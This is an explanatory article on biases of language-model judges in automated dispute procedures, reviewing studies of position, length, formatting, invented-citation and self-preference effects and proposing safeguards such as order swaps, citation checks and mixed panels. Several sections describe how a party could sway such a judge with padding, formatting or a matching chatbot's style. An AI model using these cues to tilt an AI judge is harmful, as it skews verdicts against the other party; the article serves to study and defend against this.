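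The average may be too high for ordinary debates. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The longer versions contained an extra supporting reason as well as more words. The researchers also left the opposing side's turns unchanged, so nobody answered or exposed the manipulation.

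Readers who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for other readers. An opponent who points out padding might therefore reduce its effect, although readers who were already unconvinced may have been quicker to suspect a trick.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This gap of about 22 points may not be an effect of speaking order, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order in every version. The true culprit may just have been easier to identify in the two stories where the side with the true answer spoke first than in the other two.

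### When one side uses a cue, or both do

Suppose a roofer and his customer have equally good cases, and the judge gives a padded statement 10 extra points if the other statement is plain. The table shows the roofer's chance of winning.

| | Customer writes plainly | Customer pads |
|---|---|---|
| **Roofer writes plainly** | 50% | 40% |
| **Roofer pads** | 60% | 50% |

Whatever the customer does, the roofer gains 10 points by padding, and she gains the same by padding whatever he does. If both know about the bias, both pad, and each side's chance returns to 50%. If only one knows, the other loses 10 points without having done anything wrong.

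If the judge penalises padding by 10 points, the gains become losses and both parties do best to write plainly. The party who doesn't know about the bias again does worse. It may pad because it thinks a long statement looks serious, or file a chatbot's draft without noticing an invented citation. This kind of mistake is likelier with the language models of 2026. In the rerun of CALM, these models chose the text with the false citation only 21% of the time, so adding one to an otherwise even case would lower a party's chance of winning by about 29 points.

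The effects cancel out fully only if the cue works equally well for both sides. In the rerun, an invented citation hurt the better text more than the worse one. If both sides cite invented sources, the party with the better case could end up worse off than if neither had. None of these studies put the same cue on both texts, so this is a guess from the separate results.

If the judge favours longer text, each side has a reason to pad its case a little more than the other, until the extra length stops helping or the operator stops accepting it. This contest can make the verdict worse even if neither side gains an advantage. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tested small language models as judges of debates with answers of 30 to 300 words. Most of the judges were least likely to confidently choose a false answer when answers were 90 to 120 words long. Some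 made more of these errors as answers grew longer, while Phi-4's error rate stayed fairly steady.

Any advantage from style can also cancel out if both sides draft with the same chatbot. The effects of citations can cancel out only in that both parties damage their cases.

Position bias can't cancel out within a case, because only one party can go first. Whatever one party gains, the other loses, whether or not either knows about the bias. Knowing about it helps only a party that can influence the order or object to it.

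More effort by both sides can help the party that is right. Khan and colleagues had debaters write up to 16 versions of each argument and keep the one that another model rated most persuasive. When both debaters did this, judges became more accurate, because the debater with the true answer gained more from the selection. When a single model argued for one answer with no opponent, the same selection made judges less accurate. The two-sided result may not carry over to parties who each file one unchecked statement. The debaters could support their claims with checked quotations and try out several versions of an argument first, which ordinary disputants can't do.

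A party that files no argument takes the largest risk, at least with weaker judges. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the appeals from the facts alone, then gave the judge one argument written by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7 to 11% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 to 18%, depending on how much they reasoned. Mistral Small changed its decision in 75%, Magistral Small in 86%, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning in 93%.

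Mistral Small and Magistral Small seemed to be among the hardest judges to persuade when both sides argued. Suttle and Lillis think this is probably because these models can't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so they come close to guessing when given two opposing arguments. They were also among the judges most affected by order. A party facing such a judge does far better with even a poor reply than with none, but may gain little by improving it.

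## How to reduce the effect of the cues in a dispute procedure

An operator can't remove the four biases from a language model, but can design the procedure so that they change the outcome of fewer cases. Judging each case twice, with the parties' submissions in opposite orders, will often expose a verdict that depends on position. The remedies for padding, false citations and self-preference are less complete, and few researchers have measured them on disputes. The steps below are in the order an operator would settle them when setting up a procedure.

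### Test the judge on cases like those it will decide

Norman and colleagues end their audit of 21 judges with a checklist for anyone about to use one:

1. Report how often the judge agrees with human decisions after correcting for chance.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the lean.
3. Run each prompt at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the program doesn't reuse a stored reply.
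4. Use at least two test sets, one labelled by people's preferences and one by correct answers.
5. If the judge repeats nearly all its verdicts, check its lean before calling it reliable.

The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose claimants won 80% of an operator's past cases. A judge that always finds for the claimant would agree with 80% of the decisions, but its kappa would be 0.

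Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78 if three outcomes are equally common. The rest probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out the pairs that human raters called a tie. If each side wins half the disputes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

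The fourth item matters because a judge can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Ranked by kappa among the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench, where people had voted for the answer they preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. MiniMax M2.7 was seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. For disputes, the two sets could be past cases with a clear answer and past cases on which the human decision-makers split. The checklist doesn't cover padding, citations or self-preference, so the operator has to add tests that place each of these cues on the winning side and then on the losing side.

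The computing cost is small. If the judge reads 200 past cases of 20,000 tokens each (about 15,000 words) three times in each order, it reads 24 million tokens in total. At April 2026 input prices, that costs $120 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $48 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus the cost of any reasoning the model writes. Human labels cost far more. Yang and colleagues estimated that human annotation for their study of 2,000 short chatbot answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, and a legal case takes much longer to assess.

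Testing helps the operator decide which judges to reject, but it doesn't make a judge fairer. The results hold only for the prompt and settings tested. Norman and colleagues also warn that providers sometimes change a hosted model without notice. An operator should therefore fix the model version where the provider allows it, and repeat the test at intervals.

### Judge every case in both orders

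The operator sends each case to the judge twice, with the submissions in opposite orders, and accepts the verdict only if the same party wins both times. This doubles the cost of reading the case, adding 10 cents for a 20,000-token case with Claude Opus 4.6.

The difficulty is choosing a winner when the verdicts disagree, which a benchmark can avoid by recording a tie. In the appeals experiment by Suttle and Lillis, reversal rates ranged from 11% for the most consistent judge to 58% for the least consistent. In similar disputes, each reversal would leave the case without a verdict.

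A judge with a reversal rate of 58% is less consistent than a coin toss, which would give a rate of 50%. The operator should replace such a judge instead of looking for a way to settle the 580 reversed cases in every 1,000.

For a steadier judge, the operator has three options.

**Referral to a person** is the safest choice, and it costs little extra where a human arbitrator already reviews every case, as in the American Arbitration Association's procedure. In a fully automated procedure, the operator has to pay for a person in one case out of nine, even with the best judge. Those cases will often be hard, so they will take longer than average.

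The operator could adopt a burden-of-proof rule, under which the claimant loses whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagree, on the ground that the claimant has not proved the case. This adds no expense, but it favours respondents. If the operator instead chose the order at random, claimants would win half of the unstable cases on average. Compared with that, the rule lowers claimants' overall win rate by 5.5 points at a reversal rate of 11%, and by 29 points at 58%. It also gives respondents a reason to make a case confusing, since an unstable verdict counts as a win for them. A legal burden of proof concerns the evidence for a disputed fact, and a model's sensitivity to order is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is.

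When a judge's decision changes after the parties' order is swapped, more runs help if chance caused the disagreement. Suppose the judge finds for the claimant in 9 of 10 runs when her case comes first and in 7 of 10 when it comes second. One run in each order would give conflicting decisions about a third of the time, but she wins 16 of the 20 runs overall. If she instead wins all 10 runs in one position and none in the other, the order decides the result and more runs can't settle the dispute.

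A sensible rule combines two of these options. The operator runs each order several more times, accepts the result if the same party wins a clear majority in both orders, and refers the remaining cases to a person. The operator has to fix the number of runs and the required majority in advance, because otherwise it could keep running a case until the party it preferred won.

Judging the statements in both orders doesn't reduce the effect of cues inside the text. Padding or an invented citation is present in either order, so it can produce the same wrong verdict both times. Agreement between the two verdicts is therefore no evidence that length, authority or self-preference bias is absent.

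### Limit length and standardise the form

An equal word limit takes almost no effort to impose, but none of these studies compares verdicts with and without one. A party can still pad a weak case up to the limit, and a tight limit hurts a party whose case needs more explanation. The operator can reduce that harm by limiting only the argument and accepting contracts, photographs and invoices separately.

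An operator can also keep formatting from influencing the judge by having a program convert both submissions to plain text with the same numbered paragraphs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik paired versions of the same answer, one with headings, bullet points and bold type and the other in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. With so few readers, the human figure could be off by about 13 points, but the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 would still be well above it. Without the conversion, a disputant could easily use this cue, since it works in a single submission and requires no false statement.

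Summaries go further. If one model summarises both submissions to the same length, the judge no longer sees most of the padding, formatting or personal style. How much this reduces each bias is still unknown, and the summariser can introduce errors of its own:

- It may leave out a fact that decides the case, such as the date on which a notice arrived.
- It may turn "the roofer says the delay was normal" into "the delay was normal".
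- It may repeat an invented citation without the odd details that would have made a reader suspicious.
- It may improve a badly argued case more than a well-argued one, or cut more from the longer submission.

The operator should summarise each submission in a separate request, so that one party's text can't affect the summary of the other's. Each party should then check the summary of its own case before the judge reads it. This adds time, and a party without a lawyer may not notice that the summary omits a decisive sentence. The operator can also have the judge decide a sample of cases twice, once from the original submissions and once from the summaries. If the winner changes, a person should find out whether the summary removed a cue or an argument.

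### Check every citation before the judge reads it

Newer chatbots still invent legal citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations that pointed to no real case, or to a case with a different name, fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with a 2024 GPT-4o release, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document.

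The same study tested how well language models find such errors. Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the debate study) built a set of 1,300 short texts. It contains 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022, half of them with errors that the researchers added, and 300 language-model summaries of rulings. The models checked a test portion of 390 texts and could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran in the researchers' own search program, and Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

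| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found: case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Found: name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Found: quotation altered by a word or two | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| Found: ruling misstated | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Found: wrong page number | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| Found: all errors | 84% | 67% | 63% |
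| Share of warnings that were correct | 41% | 17% | 76% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but more than half of its warnings were false, about one per text. Claude Code gave about one false warning for every six texts but missed more than a third of the errors. Without the search tools, GPT-5 found only 58% of the errors.

False warnings would make up a larger share of all warnings in a real procedure, because about one citation in four in the benchmark contains an error and most submissions should contain fewer. The figure for misstated rulings may also overstate how well the checkers perform. Most of those errors come from the 300 model-written summaries, of which 86% are wrong, so a checker that flagged every such summary would score well on them.

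A false warning about a citation can harm a party that did nothing wrong. The test texts cite 132 real sources that CourtListener's lookup can't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 reported 25%. A party that relies on a little-known decision is therefore more likely to get a false warning than one that cites famous cases. Page numbers are also hard to check, because many are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

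So an operator should use the checker to choose which citations a person reviews, and let that person decide which are false. A checker that finds nearly every false citation, like GPT-5, suits this better than one that gives fewer false warnings, provided someone has time to read the warnings. The reviewer needs access to a paid database, which Liu and colleagues say can cost up to $100 per query. The operator should pay for this access, because parties without lawyers seldom have it. Before removing a citation, the operator should give the party a few days to produce the source.

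Removing a false citation from the judge's copy keeps the judge from marking down the rest of the case because of it. If the party lied, the arbitrator can penalise the lie separately. Nobody has measured how well removing the citation works.

The benchmark covers only US court decisions. In a dispute about a roof, parties are more likely to cite building standards, product manuals and trade handbooks, and there may be no comparable database for these. Checking that a source is real and correctly quoted also doesn't show whether it is relevant to the dispute.

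### Use judges from several model families

A panel of three judges from different companies costs about three times as much as one judge, and takes six requests per case if each judge sees the case in both orders. It helps most when the judges make mistakes in different cases. If each judge is wrong in 30% of close cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 22%. If they always make mistakes in the same cases, the majority is still wrong in 30%.

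Errors caused by cues are correlated across models. In the October 2026 rerun of CALM, a cue that changed one 2026 model's verdict was much more likely to change another's. From the published overlaps, we can roughly estimate how often the majority verdict of three judges would change when the better text carries a cue.

| Cue on the better text | One judge | Majority of three, if independent | Majority of three, with the measured overlap |
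|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 16% | 7% | 13% |
| Invented citation | 37% | 30% | 35% |

(The last column assumes that the judges are equally susceptible and that their votes follow a beta-binomial distribution, a common model of correlated votes.)

By this estimate, the panel removes about a sixth of the padding effect and almost none of the citation effect, so it can't replace the citation check.

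A panel works better against self-preference. Suppose a party's chatbot comes from the same family as one of the three judges, and the other two judges are neutral and independent. The favourable judge decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time in an evenly balanced case. If self-preference raises the party's chance of winning by 30 percentage points before that judge alone, it raises it by 15 points before the panel. This reduction depends on the other two judges not preferring the same style, but they may share the preference if the three companies trained their models on similar text.

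Soumik tested a panel of judges from different model families but left its results out of the paper's tables. He cites Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that diverse panels improve reliability, but that finding doesn't show that such panels resist a cue that affects all their members the same way.

### What changes to the prompt achieve

The prompt is the cheapest thing to change. Soumik's comparison of remedies, published in April 2026 from runs made a year earlier, is the most direct evidence on which changes help. Five judges decided the same 400 MT-Bench pairs with a simple prompt and with several remedies:

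- In the order swap, the judge sees the pair in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
- With the criteria prompt, it scores each text from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and the totals decide.
- With the step-by-step prompt, it has to analyse the texts before giving a verdict.
- The combined remedy uses all three.

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and the human labels.

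| Judge | Simple prompt | Order swap | Criteria | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.463 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.445 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.480 | 0.457 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.502 | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.549 |

The combined remedy raised the share of verdicts that matched the human label by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only these gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The criteria prompt alone did little, and no remedy clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. A test of this size can miss gains below 4 or 5 points, so some of the smaller differences may be real, but they may also be noise. The paper's first version reported a 4.6-point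 gain in Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement from the order swap, which fell below 1 point in the revised figures.

Some of the benefit wouldn't carry over to a dispute procedure that must name a winner. The human raters had called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie, and the order swap raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's ties from 17 to 51, so part of its improvement probably came from matching those labels. The step-by-step prompt's effect on Claude Sonnet 4 is more encouraging, because the model's ties fell from 98 to 14 while its agreement rose by 7 points.

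Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. In the paper's first version, the step-by-step prompt improved all five judges on these pairs, by 1.5 to 13 points, and the order swap made all five worse, by 2.5 to 7 points. He therefore advises against the swap for high-stakes evaluation. The swap lost points because every disagreement became a tie, which LLMBar counts as an error. His advice doesn't suit a dispute procedure, where the operator would run those cases again or refer them to a person.

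A prompt can reduce one bias and increase another. In the first version's figures, the combined remedy cut the preference for formatted text, averaged over four of the judges, from 0.84 to 0.58, where the score is the share of verdicts for the formatted text minus the share for the plain one. The formatted text always came first in those pairs, so some of the reduction may come from the swap. In the revised figures, the combined remedy raised the average preference for longer text from 0.18 to 0.33 on the same kind of scale. An operator who adopts the combined prompt should therefore also limit length and retest the judge with padded texts.

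To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge compare the two texts on one quality at a time instead of immediately choosing an overall winner. They expected these smaller comparisons to depend less on a general impression. The change requires only a new prompt, and it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. If that average held for LongCat-Flash-Chat, its self-preference score would fall from 31 points to about 21.

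### What to tell the parties about the judge

Parties have good reason to want to know which model will judge them, because they can then look up its known weaknesses, object to it if it did badly in tests, and avoid habits that it penalises. But a party that knows the model can also have it draft their statement, which could help or backfire, depending on the judge. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because a company with hundreds of cases can still work out which model the operator uses, which gives it an advantage over a customer with only one case.

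The operator can publish most test results without helping either side cheat. If both parties know that the judge penalises padding and invented sources, both have a reason to write short, accurate statements. Knowing which position the judge favours is also little help to a party when the judge sees both orders. Self-preference is the exception, because a party who knows about it can choose the chatbot whose writing the judge favours. The operator should therefore prefer judges with little self-preference in either direction.

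A further safeguard is to approve several judges, publish the list and the test results, and draw the judge or panel at random after both submissions are in. Each party can then prepare for the kind of judge it will face, but can't match its style to a particular model. The award should identify the model, its version and the prompt, and give the result for each order of the submissions. The losing party needs these details to ask for a rerun or to show that a cue decided the case.
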